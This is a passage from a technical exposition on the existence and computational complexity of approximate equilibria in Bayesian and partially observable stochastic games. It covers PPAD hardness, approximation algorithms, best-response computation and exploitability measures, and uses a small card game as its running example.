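3. Almost every type therefore clearly favours one action. Types with first digit 1 favour the same action as the type in the next state, and types with first digit −1 favour the other one. Changing any single digit in the sequence, however late, reverses the favoured action.
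4. If a strategy is measurable, one can predict the favoured action with, say, 99 percent accuracy from some finite number of digits. But changing the next digit after these reverses the action and leaves the prediction the same. Both sequences are equally likely, so the prediction is right only half the time, which is a contradiction.

The game does have an equilibrium in non-measurable strategies. The players' uncertainty links the states into countable groups. Within each group, one can choose an action for one state arbitrarily and work out the rest by copying or reversing it. But there are uncountably many groups, and no explicit rule makes all the arbitrary choices at once. Hellman excludes such strategies because nobody can construct them and their expected utilities are undefined. The game still has no measurable ε-equilibrium after small changes to the payoffs.

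Hellman's game still has ex ante ε-equilibria. We can build one by cutting the chain at some stage $K$. All types beyond stage $K$ play U, and the types up to stage $K$ play best responses, worked out backwards from stage $K$. Only the types beyond stage $K$ can gain by deviating, by at most 0.3 each, and they are so rare that each player's ex ante gain is below $1/2^K$. With $K = 10$, this is less than 0.001. These strategies do not converge as $K$ grows, because each time $K$ increases by one, half of the types at every earlier stage reverse their action.

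Such a cut is not always possible. Simon and Tomkowicz constructed a three-player game with no measurable ε-equilibrium, even ex ante, for any ε up to 1/1000. Some payoffs in that game are as high as 2,000, so if payoffs were rescaled to run from 0 to 1, an ε of 1/1000 would become only about one part in two million. Each choice in the game depends on the choices in two further states instead of one, and these dependencies branch so fast that bad play in a rare set of states cannot cut them off.

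Simon and Tomkowicz (2022), in *A measure theoretic paradox from a continuous colouring rule*, then found a two-player game with the same property for small enough ε. *A Continuous Paradoxical Colouring Rule Using Group Action* (2021) constructs another, with a proof that relies partly on computer calculations, and leaves open how large ε can be in examples of this type. So when two players have a continuum of types, an ex ante ε-BNE may fail to exist for some positive ε. Merging the types into finitely many groups always produces a game with an exact equilibrium, but in these examples, however fine the grouping, some player could gain more than ε by deviating from that equilibrium in the original game.

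## Why approximate equilibria are the target: the cost of computation

Every finite two-player game has an exact equilibrium in mixed strategies, but the existence proof gives no fast way to find it. The amount of computation needed to find an ε-equilibrium depends on ε and on how we write the game down. A table of policies, a list of types and the rules of a POSG can describe the same game at very different lengths.

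### How fast policies multiply

With two signals and two actions per step, three steps gave each player 16,384 deterministic policies. Five steps give 2 + 4 + 8 + 16 + 32 = 62 signal histories, and therefore $2^{62}$ policies, or about $4.6 \times 10^{18}$. A table like the one for the card game, with a cell for each pair of policies, would have about $2 \times 10^{37}$ cells. In general, with $|Z|$ signals, $|A|$ actions and $T$ steps, the number of policies is

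$$|A|^{\,|Z| + |Z|^2 + \cdots + |Z|^T}.$$

A sixth step would raise the number of policies per player to $2^{126}$. If the players used only the current signal and the step number, each would have just $2^{10}$ = 1,024 policies over five steps, but an opponent with a longer memory might be able to exploit such a player.

Zero-sum games with perfect recall can be solved with a linear program whose size grows with the number of histories instead of the number of policies, so a huge payoff table does not by itself make a game hard. In general-sum games, finding an equilibrium can be hard even when the table is small enough to store.

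### Irrational probabilities

A finite two-player game with rational payoffs always has an equilibrium in rational probabilities, which a computer can write down as fractions. A common argument for approximation, that equilibrium probabilities can be irrational, therefore applies only to games with three or more players. *Efficiently Computing Equilibria in Budget-Aggregation Games* (2025) cites three-player games with integer payoffs whose only equilibrium consists entirely of irrational probabilities.

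To see why, fix the policies that each player uses with positive probability. In equilibrium, all the policies a player uses must have the same expected payoff, and no other policy may have a higher one. With two players, these conditions are linear in the opponent's probabilities. If a system of linear equations and inequalities with rational coefficients has a solution, it has a rational one, such as 1/3 and 2/3 in the card game. With three players, the conditions contain products of two opponents' probabilities. For example, suppose two opponents each raise independently with probability $y$, and player 1 is indifferent only if the probability that both raise is 1/2. Then $y^2 = 1/2$, so $y$ is irrational.

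Two-player Bayesian games and finite POSGs with rational data also have rational equilibria, because the entries in their policy tables are rational. We could find an exact equilibrium by choosing a set of policies for each player to use with positive probability, solving the resulting linear conditions, and repeating this for every combination of sets. The card game has 15 × 3 = 45 such combinations, but a game with 100 policies per player has about $10^{60}$, so the obstacle to computing exact equilibria of two-player games is time.

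*FIXP-Completeness in Second-Price Auctions* (2026) describes the same divide in terms of complexity classes. Finding an exact equilibrium with three players is as hard as any problem in FIXP, the class of problems that can be solved by finding a fixed point of a function built from ordinary arithmetic, including multiplication. Allowing only piecewise linear functions narrows FIXP to a class called PPAD, which contains the two-player problem.

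### Following a line to its end

The standard problem in PPAD is about a directed graph with $2^n$ vertices, each named by a string of $n$ bits. At most one edge leads into each vertex and at most one leads out, so the graph consists of separate lines and loops. Two short programs describe the graph, which is too large to write out, by computing the vertex before and the vertex after any given one. We know one vertex where a line starts, and we have to find any other vertex where a line starts or ends.

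There must be one, because the line we know about has to end somewhere. But following it may take up to $2^n$ steps. When $n = 62$, that many steps would take about 146 years at a billion steps per second. The programs might allow a shortcut, but no one knows of one that always works.

A problem is in PPAD if we can convert it into this one in polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps is at most a fixed power of the length of the input. It is PPAD-complete if we can also convert every other problem in PPAD into it. A polynomial-time algorithm for any PPAD-complete problem would therefore give one for every problem in PPAD. Nobody has found such an algorithm or proved that none exists, so the hardness results below are conditional.

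The theory of NP-completeness does not fit here because it mostly concerns whether a solution exists, and an equilibrium always exists. Rubinstein (2016), in *Settling the complexity of computing approximate two-player Nash equilibria*, gives this as the reason hardness proofs in PPAD are so difficult.

Finding a two-player equilibrium is in PPAD because the Lemke–Howson algorithm finds an exact equilibrium by following a path of this kind. Each step changes one policy in the set under consideration, and in the worst case the path has exponentially many steps.

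### From lines to games

Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou showed that, conversely, a line problem can be turned into a game. They draw the lines through a cube and define a continuous function on it whose fixed points lie only at the ends of lines. A circuit of simple arithmetic gates computes the function, and its output is wired back to its input, so consistent values on the wires describe a fixed point. They then replace each gate with a small game that simulates it.

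These games represent a number between 0 and 1 as the probability that a player chooses action 1. Rubinstein describes a game that multiplies a number by a constant $\zeta$ between 0 and 1, using an input player $v_1$, an output player $v_2$ and a referee $w$. Let $x_1$ and $x_2$ be the probabilities that $v_1$ and $v_2$ choose action 1.

- The referee earns $\zeta$ by choosing 0 when $v_1$ chooses 1, and earns 1 by choosing 1 when $v_2$ chooses 1. It therefore compares $\zeta x_1$ with $x_2$.
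- The output player earns 1 by choosing the opposite of what the referee chooses.

If $x_2$ were larger than $\zeta x_1$, the referee would choose 1 and $v_2$ would respond by always choosing 0, but then $x_2$ would be 0, which is not larger than $\zeta x_1$. If $x_2$ were smaller than $\zeta x_1$, the referee would choose 0 and $v_2$ would always choose 1, but then $x_2$ would no longer be smaller. So $x_2 = \zeta x_1$ in equilibrium, and in a well-supported ε-equilibrium this holds to within ε.

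Joining many such games produces a polymatrix game, a network in which each player plays a separate two-player game with each neighbour, uses the same action in all of them, and adds up the payoffs. The last step reduces this network to a two-player game. Each of the two players controls half the network and picks one member of that half and an action for that member. A side game makes them pick all members about equally often.

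This step works only for very small ε. If the network has $n$ members per side, each comes up about one time in $n$, so a mistake by one member barely lowers the payoff of the player in charge, and a larger ε would allow it. Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou needed an exponentially small ε. Xi Chen, Xiaotie Deng and Shang-Hua Teng improved this to a polynomially small one. Their theorem, as stated in *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria in Extensive-Form Games is in PPAD* (2026), is that finding a $1/r$-equilibrium of a game with $r$ policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1 is PPAD-hard.

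For 1,000 policies, that means $\epsilon = 0.001$. Unless every problem in PPAD can be solved in polynomial time, no algorithm can find ε-equilibria of all two-player games in time polynomial in both $r$ and $1/\epsilon$. The theorem also applies to Bayesian games, since an ordinary game is a Bayesian game with one type per player.

Correlated equilibria can also be hard to compute. In an ordinary payoff table, a linear program finds one quickly. For games of several steps, *Computing Normal-Form Correlated Equilibria* proves that finding an exact one is in PPAD, and that it is PPAD-hard for mixtures of quadratic size. In the hardness proof, a public coin flip determines whether the players play a hard game or a matching game. The matching game forces the mediator's recommendations to be nearly independent, so the players' separate mixed strategies are close to a Nash equilibrium of the hard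 game.

### Turning each type into a player

A Bayesian game with 20 types per player and two actions per type has $2^{20}$, or about a million, policies per player. But the common prior and the utilities consist of only a few thousand numbers, and we can work with those directly by treating each type as a separate player, as Selten proposed. I will call these players agents.

1. Create an agent for every type that has positive probability. Its actions are the actions of that type.
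2. Link every agent of player 1 to every agent of player 2. Two agents of the same player have no link, because they never take part in the same game.
3. On the link between $t_1$ and $t_2$, pay each agent the original utility times the probability it assigns to meeting the other. Agent $t_1$ gets $p(t_2 \mid t_1)\,u_1(t_1, t_2, a_1, a_2)$, and agent $t_2$ gets $p(t_1 \mid t_2)\,u_2(t_1, t_2, a_1, a_2)$.
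4. Add up each agent's payoffs over its links.

The sum for agent $t_1$ equals the interim expected utility of type $t_1$, so the agent's gain from deviating equals the type's interim gain. A strategy profile is therefore an ε-equilibrium of the network if and only if it is an interim ε-BNE of the Bayesian game, even when the types are correlated.

The card game becomes a network of three agents, with red and black each linked to player 2:

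| Link | Actions | Payoff of the red or black agent | Payoff of player 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red | raise, meet | 2 | −1 |
| Red | raise, pass | 1 | −1/2 |
| Red | fold, either | 1 | −1/2 |
| Black | raise, meet | −2 | 1 |
| Black | raise, pass | 1 | −1/2 |
| Black | fold, either | −1 | 1/2 |

Player 2's payoffs are half what they were because she considers each colour equally likely at the start. Suppose red always raises and black raises half the time. If player 2 meets, she gets −1 on the red link and ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 on the black link, for a total of −0.25, the same as in the table of policies.

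### Constant ε is still hard with many types

The theorem of Chen, Deng and Teng does not cover two-player payoff tables when ε is a constant such as 0.01. For two-player Bayesian games, however, Rubinstein proved that finding an ε-BNE is PPAD-complete for some constant ε above zero, even if each player has only 14 actions. This ε does not shrink as the number of types grows.

He first proves that computing an ε-equilibrium of a polymatrix game is hard for constant ε, using a function that moves every point by at least a constant distance, except near the ends of lines. In the resulting network, each player has two actions and at most three links. The network is also bipartite, meaning that its players fall into two groups with links only between the groups. In the multiplication game, for example, the referee is in one group, and the input and output players are in the other.

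The proof then reverses the type-agent construction. The members of one group become player 1's types, and the members of the other become player 2's. Chance picks a link at random, and each player learns which member is at his or her end of it.

In Rubinstein's Bayesian games, a player's utility may depend on both actions but only on the player's own type. The actions must therefore identify the types to determine which game's payoffs apply, so Rubinstein has each player choose a member of the network and an action for it. Naming the wrong member gives a payoff of 0 and naming the right one gives a payoff between 1/2 and 1, so in an ε-BNE each type names the wrong member with probability at most about 2ε. To keep the number of actions constant, he replaces the names with seven colours, chosen so that no member has two neighbours of the same colour. Each player then has 14 actions, two for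 each colour. If utilities may depend on both types, as in the definition used here, two actions per type are enough.

Rubinstein's hardness result holds for a constant ε in the Bayesian game because his ε is interim. In the reduction to a two-player table, each member comes up so rarely that its mistakes have little effect on the expected payoff. Each member also comes up rarely in the Bayesian game, but the interim condition measures its gain after it has come up.

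Rubinstein's constant is small, and he does not compute it. *Pure-Circuit* (Deligkas, Hollender and colleagues, 2022) made explicit constants possible with a simpler PPAD-complete problem, in which every wire carries 0, 1 or an undefined value. Its characteristic gate copies an input of 0 or 1 to two outputs; if the input is undefined, at least one output must still be 0 or 1. The paper uses this problem to show that finding an ε-equilibrium of a two-action polymatrix game is PPAD-hard for every ε below $2\sqrt{73} - 17$, about 0.088, if each player's total payoff lies between 0 and 1.

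*Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* cites 0.088 only for polymatrix games, and it would be wrong to quote it for Bayesian games without further argument. The type-agent construction turns every Bayesian game into a network, so algorithms for networks also work for Bayesian games. A hardness proof must instead turn networks into Bayesian games, and only bipartite networks come from two-player Bayesian games. The payoff scale can also change. If a member has three equally likely neighbours, its interim utility is the average of three payoffs instead of their sum. The constant stays the same only if the hard network is bipartite and we scale each type's interim payoffs, instead of the original utilities, to run from 0 to 1.

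### An algorithm for two actions per type

The same paper, which Panagiotis Kanellopoulos and Themistoklis Melissourgos published in October 2026, gives the 0.191-interim guarantee for two actions per type, which is the best known. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the size of the prior and the utilities.

Call the two actions 0 and 1, and fix a number $p$ between 0 and 1/2. Each agent is undecided, settled on 0, or settled on 1. An undecided agent plays each action with probability 1/2. A settled agent plays its chosen action with probability $1-p$ and the other with probability $p$. All agents start undecided. The algorithm repeatedly looks for an undecided agent for whom one action is at least as good as the other, whatever probabilities between $p$ and $1-p$ its undecided opponents use. That agent then settles on that action. Settled agents never switch or become undecided again,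 so the process soon stops. The paper carries out these checks with Boolean circuits, but the idea is the same.

An agent that has settled plays its best response with probability $1-p$ and the other action, which is worse by at most 1, with probability $p$. Its deviation gain is therefore at most $p$.

For an undecided agent, let $c$ be the advantage of action 1 over action 0 when all its undecided opponents play 1/2. As those opponents vary their probabilities from 0 to 1, the advantage ranges from $c - s$ to $c + s$ for some $s$. It must stay between −1 and 1, so

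$$|c| + s \le 1.$$

If the opponents' probabilities stay between $p$ and $1-p$, the range shrinks to $c \pm (1-2p)s$. The agent is still undecided, so this range must include both signs or at least reach zero. Therefore

$$|c| \le (1-2p)\,s \le (1-2p)(1-|c|), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad |c| \le \frac{1-2p}{2(1-p)}.$$

The agent already plays its better action half the time, so it can gain only $|c|/2$. Taking both kinds of agent together, no deviation gain exceeds

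$$\max\left(p,\; \frac{1-2p}{4(1-p)}\right).$$

With $p = 0$, this is 1/4. As $p$ grows, the first term rises and the second falls. They are equal when $4p^2 - 6p + 1 = 0$, which gives $p = (3-\sqrt5)/4 \approx 0.19098$. A slightly larger rational $p$ gives the guarantee of 0.191. An earlier method for polymatrix games guaranteed 1/5.

In the card game, red immediately settles on raising, because raising is better than folding whenever player 2 meets with positive probability. Black gains $2 - 3m$ by raising instead of folding if player 2 meets with probability $m$. This is positive at $m = 0.191$ and negative at $m = 0.809$, so black stays undecided, and so does player 2. In the resulting strategies, red raises with probability 0.809, black raises half the time, and player 2 meets half the time. The deviation gains are about 0.10 dollars for red, 0.25 for black and 0.17 for player 2. After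 scaling each agent's payoffs, these gains are about 0.10, 0.08 and 0.12, well within the guarantee.

For two-action polymatrix games, nobody knows whether finding an ε-equilibrium is easy or hard when ε is between 0.088 and 0.191. The guarantee is weaker with more actions per type. An earlier algorithm by Deligkas and three colleagues achieves an ε arbitrarily close to 1/2 in polymatrix games with any number of actions. The type-agent construction extends this algorithm to Bayesian games.

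### When the game is a payoff table: small mixtures

Suppose we have the complete payoff table of a two-player game, with $n$ policies per player and payoffs between 0 and 1. Richard Lipton, Evangelos Markakis and Aranyak Mehta showed in 2003 that such a game always has an ε-equilibrium in which each player mixes only on the order of $\log n$ policies.

The proof samples from an exact equilibrium $(\sigma_1, \sigma_2)$, in which the players earn $v_1$ and $v_2$. Let $\hat\sigma_2$ play each of $k$ policies drawn independently from $\sigma_2$ with probability $1/k$, and define $\hat\sigma_1$ in the same way from $\sigma_1$. The utility of any policy $\pi_1$ against $\hat\sigma_2$ is the average of $k$ independent numbers between 0 and 1, each with expected value $U_1(\pi_1, \sigma_2)$. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on sampling error, this average differs from its expected value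 by more than $\epsilon/2$ with probability at most $2e^{-k\epsilon^2/2}$.

There are $2n$ such averages, one for each policy of each player. The probability that any of them is off by more than $\epsilon/2$ is at most $4n e^{-k\epsilon^2/2}$, which is below 1 if

$$k > \frac{2 \ln(4n)}{\epsilon^2}.$$

So at least one possible sample has no error larger than $\epsilon/2$. In that sample, every policy player 1 uses came from $\sigma_1$ and was a best response to $\sigma_2$, so it now earns at least $v_1 - \epsilon/2$. No policy earns more than $v_1 + \epsilon/2$. The same is true for player 2, so the sampled pair is a well-supported ε-equilibrium.

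For the five-step POSG with $2^{62}$ policies per player, $k$ = 8,873 is enough for an ε of 0.1, if expected utilities lie between 0 and 1. A tiny fraction of the policies is therefore enough for a good approximate equilibrium, so algorithms that build up a small set of policies may find one. But the proof doesn't give us a way to choose the policies, because it draws them from an equilibrium that we don't have.

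Trying every possible sample finds the right one in time $n^{O(\log n)}$ for constant ε. This grows faster than any polynomial but much more slowly than $2^n$. The method is faster than an exact search only in very large games. With 100 policies per player and an ε of 0.1, each player has about $10^{150}$ possible samples, so finding an exact equilibrium by trying all $10^{60}$ combinations of policies would be quicker.

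Rubinstein's 2016 paper shows that, for some constant ε, no algorithm can find an ε-approximate equilibrium of a game with $N$ policies much faster than $N^{\log N}$ if the "exponential time hypothesis for PPAD" holds. This hypothesis states that the line problem with programs of size $n$ takes about $2^n$ steps. Rubinstein converts the line problem into a two-player game with about $N = 2^{\sqrt n}$ policies, each of which describes about $\sqrt n$ bits of a vertex. Error-correcting codes spread the information so widely that even an approximate equilibrium reveals the end of a line. Since $N^{\log_2 N} = 2^n$, an algorithm much faster than $N^{\log N}$ would solve the line problem faster than the hypothesis allows.

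The hypothesis is modelled on the older exponential time hypothesis, which concerns the logical problem 3-SAT. In October 2026, OpenAI's models disproved the older hypothesis, as Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI announces new discoveries in mathematics, computer science and physics*. Rubinstein's result still stands for now. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) note in *Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* that the new 3-SAT algorithms reduce the exponent only by a power of the logarithm of $n$, and that the PPAD version already allows for reductions of that size. But the failure of such a widely used assumption is a reason to be less confident in related ones.

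A simple polynomial-time method guarantees an ε of 1/2. It starts with any policy for player 1, finds player 2's best response to it, and then finds player 1's best response to that. Player 1 mixes his two policies equally, and player 2 plays her one. Player 1 is then playing a best response half the time, and player 2 is best responding to the policy he plays the other half. Each can gain at most 1 on the remaining half of the probability, so at most 1/2 overall. In the card game, starting from RR gives an equal mixture of RR and RF against M, where player 1 could gain 0.25 by changing his policy and player 2 could gain nothing by changing hers.

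Better algorithms have slowly lowered the guarantee. Haralampos Tsaknakis and Paul Spirakis reached about 0.3393, and Deligkas, Fasoulakis and Markakis reached 1/3. The best so far, which Deng and colleagues attribute to Li and Li (2026), is about 0.3095. Each algorithm can get as close to its figure as one likes. Rubinstein showed that the problem is hard for a far smaller constant, and its difficulty between that constant and 0.3095 is an open question.

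These guarantees are worse than the 0.191 for Bayesian games, but they apply to a different problem. A payoff table with two policies per player is easy to solve exactly, and tables become hard when players have many policies. A Bayesian game with only two actions per type can still be hard because it can have many types. To run a table algorithm on such a game, we would first have to write out its payoff table, which takes time exponential in the number of types.

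Finding an approximate equilibrium of a game given as a payoff table is even harder with more than two players. Deng and colleagues show that, under the PPAD hypothesis, for every constant ε below 1 there is a fixed number of players for which no polynomial-time algorithm always finds an ε-equilibrium.

### Average ε and the PCP theorem for PPAD

Rubinstein's theorem about Bayesian games leaves open whether an ex ante ε is easier to reach than an interim one. An algorithm could satisfy the ex ante condition even if a small share of types still had large gains from deviating. Proving that the ex ante condition is no easier requires a network problem that remains hard when some members are allowed to fail.

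Yakov Babichenko, Christos Papadimitriou and Aviad Rubinstein conjectured in 2016 that such problems exist. Their conjecture is about the circuits with feedback described above. *Fisher Markets with Approximately Optimal Bundles* (2026) states it as the claim that there are constants ε and δ for which it is PPAD-hard to find values that satisfy all but a fraction δ of the gates to within ε. The conjecture is called "PCP for PPAD" after the PCP ("probabilistically checkable proofs") theorem, which established a similar fact about NP.

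In October 2026, OpenAI published a proof generated with one of its models. *Exploring the Tractability Frontier of Hylland-Zeckhauser Models* (2026) distinguishes two forms of the statement, and the proof establishes the stronger one. In that form, the conversion from the line problem is quasilinear, meaning that the circuit is only slightly longer than the programs it came from.

The consequence for ex ante equilibria takes only a few steps:

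1. Replace the gates with small games, as before. Each member of the network takes part in only a few gates, so if only a small fraction of the members have large deviation gains, only a small fraction of the gates fail. It is therefore PPAD-hard to find strategies under which nearly all members have small gains.
2. Turn the network into a Bayesian game by letting chance pick a random link. No member has more than three links, so the types of each player are equally likely to within a factor of three.
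3. Suppose an algorithm finds an ex ante ε′-BNE. Each player's ex ante gain is the average of the gains of the types, so the types that gain more than ε have a total probability of at most ε′/ε. With ε′ = 0.0001 and ε = 0.01, for instance, that is 1 percent.
4. If ε′ is a small enough constant, nearly all types have small gains, and the algorithm has solved the hard problem.

Finding an ex ante ε-BNE is therefore PPAD-hard for some constant ε, even with a constant number of actions per type. Averaging over types does not make the problem easy in general.

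Under the exponential time hypothesis for PPAD, the quasilinear form also implies that the time needed grows almost exponentially with the number of types. This lower bound is close to the best possible because, with two actions per type, one can try every combination of probabilities on a grid whose spacing is proportional to ε, and the number of combinations is exponential in the number of types.

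The proof does not provide a useful value of ε. *Tight Inapproximability for Generalized Circuits* gives a polynomial-time algorithm whenever the fraction δ of gates allowed to fail is above 1/5. The same paper shows that if every gate has to hold, the problem is PPAD-complete for every constant ε below 1/6 and solvable in polynomial time from 1/6 upward.

### Deterministic equilibria and short descriptions

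Randomising can be awkward in practice, so one may prefer an equilibrium in which each player uses a single policy. The card game has no such equilibrium, and its best deterministic pairs, such as RF against M, are only 0.5-BNEs.

Vincent Conitzer and Tuomas Sandholm proved that deciding whether a two-player Bayesian game has a deterministic equilibrium is NP-complete. Checking a given pair of policies is easy because it only requires comparing each type's actions, but the number of pairs grows exponentially with the number of types. Finding a mixed equilibrium with a particular property, such as giving player 1 at least a certain utility, can also be NP-hard. But finding any mixed equilibrium, with no required property, is in PPAD, and theorists do not expect it to be NP-hard.

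These results measure running time against the length of a table or a list of types, but the rules of a POSG can be much shorter than either. If a game has two states, and each player has two actions and two signals, then 42 numbers specify the initial distribution, signal probabilities, transition probabilities and rewards, whatever the horizon. If that game lasts 20 steps, a deterministic policy has to specify an action for each of more than two million sequences of signals. Even writing down an equilibrium can therefore take time exponential in the length of the rules.

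It is also hard to decide whether two players with the same rewards have a pair of policies that gives them at least a certain expected utility. Daniel Bernstein, Robert Givan, Neil Immerman and Shlomo Zilberstein proved in 2002 that this problem is complete for NEXP, the class of problems whose solutions an algorithm can check in exponential time. Some problems in NEXP provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, so this result, unlike the others here, doesn't rest on an unproved assumption. It concerns the best equilibrium of a cooperative game, and finding an arbitrary equilibrium may be easier.

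If player 2 has only one action, an equilibrium is an optimal policy for player 1 in a one-player problem with hidden states. Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis proved in 1987 that finding such a policy is PSPACE-hard, which makes it at least as hard as every problem in NP. Finding an exact equilibrium from the rules of a POSG is therefore hard in the worst case, even in zero-sum games, and so is computing a best response to a fixed opponent.

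## Computing a best response and measuring epsilon

To check whether a pair of mixed strategies is an ε-BNE, we need a best response for each player. Computing one is usually easier than finding an equilibrium, because only one player is choosing a strategy. If player 2's mixed strategy is fixed, player 1 can treat her as part of the environment, like the deck of cards.

### A one-player problem with a hidden state

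A one-player problem in which the state changes from step to step and the player receives only partial signals about it is called a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP. To turn a POSG into a POMDP for player 1, we have to enlarge the state. The original state $s$ is not enough to predict what player 2 will do next, since her action also depends on the policy she drew before play and on what she has observed. The enlarged state is therefore

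$$x = (s, \pi_2, h_2).$$

Player 2's policy $\pi_2$ stays fixed throughout. After player 1 chooses $a_1$, player 2 plays $a_2 = \pi_2(h_2)$. Chance then draws the next state $s'$ and the signals $z_1'$ and $z_2'$, and player 2's history becomes $h_2' = (h_2, a_2, z_2')$.

Player 1 sees only his own signals, so he needs a belief $b(x)$, the probability of each enlarged state given his own history. After action $a_1$ and signal $z_1'$, Bayes' rule gives

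$$b'(s', \pi_2, h_2') = \frac{1}{P(z_1' \mid b, a_1)} \sum_{s} b(s, \pi_2, h_2)\, p(s' \mid s, a_1, a_2)\, q(z_1', z_2' \mid s').$$

Because player 2's strategy is given, the belief is an ordinary calculation.

The state must include the drawn policy because a player can learn about it during play. Suppose the card players play two hands, and player 1 draws either RR or RF with equal probability and uses it for both. If he raises in the first hand and player 2 passes without seeing player 1's card, RR becomes twice as likely as RF, so the probability that he bluffs on a black card in the second hand rises from 1/2 to 2/3. If we first convert the opponent's mixed strategy to a behavioural policy, as Kuhn's theorem allows, we can leave $\pi_2$ out of the state because the history then carries the same information.

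### Working backwards over beliefs

Let $V_t(b)$ be the most that player 1 can expect to earn from step $t$ onward with belief $b$. After the last step there is nothing left to earn, so $V_{T+1} = 0$. For earlier steps,

$$V_t(b) = \max_{a_1} \Big[ \sum_x b(x)\, r_1(s, a_1, \pi_2(h_2)) + \sum_{z_1'} P(z_1' \mid b, a_1)\, V_{t+1}(b') \Big].$$

The calculation starts with the beliefs possible at the last step and works back to the first. The maximising actions form a best response.

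In the card game, suppose player 1 mixes RR and RF equally, and we want player 2's best response. She has to consider four combinations of card and policy:

| Card, policy | Before play | After a raise | If she meets | If she passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Red, RR | 1/4 | 1/3 | −2 | −1 |
| Red, RF | 1/4 | 1/3 | −2 | −1 |
| Black, RR | 1/4 | 1/3 | 2 | −1 |
| Black, RF | 1/4 | 0 | (he folds) | (he folds) |

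After a raise, the card is red with probability 2/3, and she does best to meet, as we saw earlier. Her value at this belief is −2/3. One step earlier, she expects a raise with probability 3/4 and a fold with probability 1/4, and a fold earns her 1. Her best-response utility is therefore ¾ × (−2/3) + ¼ × 1 = −0.25, which agrees with the table of policies.

If the card is red with probability $\rho$ after a raise, meeting earns player 2 an expected $2 - 4\rho$ and passing earns her −1. Her value is the larger of the two, so its graph is two line segments that meet at $\rho = 3/4$. In any finite POMDP, the expected utility of each plan for the rest of the game is linear in the belief. The value is the maximum over these plans, so it is convex in the belief.

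### How much computation a best response takes

To find a best response in a one-step Bayesian game, one only has to compare the actions of each type. In a game of several steps, one backward pass over the game tree is enough. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) uses such a pass to replace a repeated equilibrium calculation when the opponent's strategy is fixed. But the tree grows exponentially with the horizon. A player with two signals and two actions per step has 42 histories in a game of three steps and about 730 billion in a game of 20.

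The PSPACE-hardness result of Papadimitriou and Tsitsiklis applies to this problem, even if the horizon is shorter than the number of states. PSPACE is the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the input length. A best-response algorithm can stay within this limit by examining one history at a time and reusing the memory, but every known algorithm takes exponential time in the worst case.

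Careful programming still makes a large difference. In *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025) computed exact best responses in five games, each with 6 to 27 million observations and 236 million to 29 billion states in the full tree. The games include Phantom Tic-Tac-Toe, in which players cannot see each other's marks, and Liar's Dice with two five-sided dice per player. Their program never stores the whole tree or payoff matrix. For each sequence of a player's own observations and actions, it sums the payoffs that follow, weighted by the probabilities of the chance events and opponent actions that lead to them. It then works backwards from the last step, picking the best action at each observation.

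This is the belief calculation without the division by $P(z_1' \mid b, a_1)$, which affects all actions at an observation equally. In the card game, meeting scores ¼ × (−2 − 2 + 2) = −½ and passing scores −¾, so meeting is still better. The two best responses take 30 to 90 seconds in total. OpenSpiel, the standard software library for such games, ran out of memory on all five games, even with 256 gigabytes. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026) puts the limit for its own exact method at about 100,000 observations, so such limits often depend more on the implementation than on the problem.

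### Sum, mean or maximum

Computing each player's best response gives two deviation gains, $g_1$ and $g_2$. Their sum is usually called NashConv, and their mean is often called "exploitability". The larger gain is the smallest ε for which the strategy pair is an ε-BNE.

| | Equal mixtures | RF against M |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of players 1 and 2 | 0.125 and 0.125 | 0 and 0.5 |
| Sum | 0.25 | 0.5 |
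| Mean | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Maximum (ε) | 0.125 | 0.5 |

ε always lies between the mean and the sum. A paper that reports only a mean of 0.01 has therefore shown that the pair is a 0.02-BNE, but not necessarily a 0.01-BNE.

Holeček and Lisý (2026), in *NashDreamer*, report the sum of the two players' gains, while *StratFormer* (2026) divides it by two. Rudolph and colleagues define exploitability as the mean, which in a zero-sum game is what a worst-case opponent would win on average by playing each side half the time. The formula in their appendix omits the division by two, but they appear to have used the mean throughout, because their reported results never exceed 1, the largest possible mean when payoffs run from −1 to 1. Martin and Sandholm (2022), in *Finding mixed-strategy equilibria of continuous-action games without gradients using randomized policy networks*, define ε as the largest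 gain and NashConv as the sum.

In zero-sum games, "exploitability" can also mean the amount by which a single strategy's worst-case utility falls short of the equilibrium value. In the equal mixture, player 1's strategy guarantees him only 0.25 instead of 1/3, a shortfall of 1/12. Player 2's strategy lets him earn 0.5, a shortfall of 1/6 for her. The shortfalls and the deviation gains both add up to 0.25, but the larger shortfall is 1/6, while ε is 0.125. *Approximate Exploitability* (Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues, 2020) defines an ε-Nash equilibrium by the larger shortfall, so its ε can differ from the one used here.

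### Learned responses give lower bounds

Some games are too large for any exact method. Timbers and colleagues describe computing an exact best response as barely feasible in limit Texas hold'em, which has about $10^{14}$ decision points, and infeasible in the no-limit game, which has about $10^{160}$. One can instead search for a good response, for example with reinforcement learning, which improves a policy by trial and error. The gain from any response found this way is only a lower bound on the player's deviation gain, so a failed search does not show that the deviation gain is small.

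Timbers and colleagues trained responders that combine a neural network with tree search. At each decision, the responder repeatedly samples a complete situation, including the opponent's hidden cards, from the exact belief implied by the opponent's known policy. It plays each sample forward and chooses an action that does well on average. In small games, they could compare the results with the exact sum of gains:

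| Game | Opponent's policy | Learned response | Exact | Share found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leduc poker | Random | 4.07 | 4.74 | 86% |
| Leduc poker | Trained by self-play | 4.46 | 4.78 | 93% |
| Liar's Dice | Random | 1.47 | 1.56 | 94% |
| Liar's Dice | Trained by self-play | 1.53 | 1.58 | 97% |

Leduc poker is a simplified game with six cards and two betting rounds. In Leduc, the responder found more than 99 percent of the gain against the random policy when it used a table of values instead of a neural network. An exact best response takes about 30 microseconds to compute and the learned one takes 150 seconds, so learning makes sense only when exact calculation is impossible.

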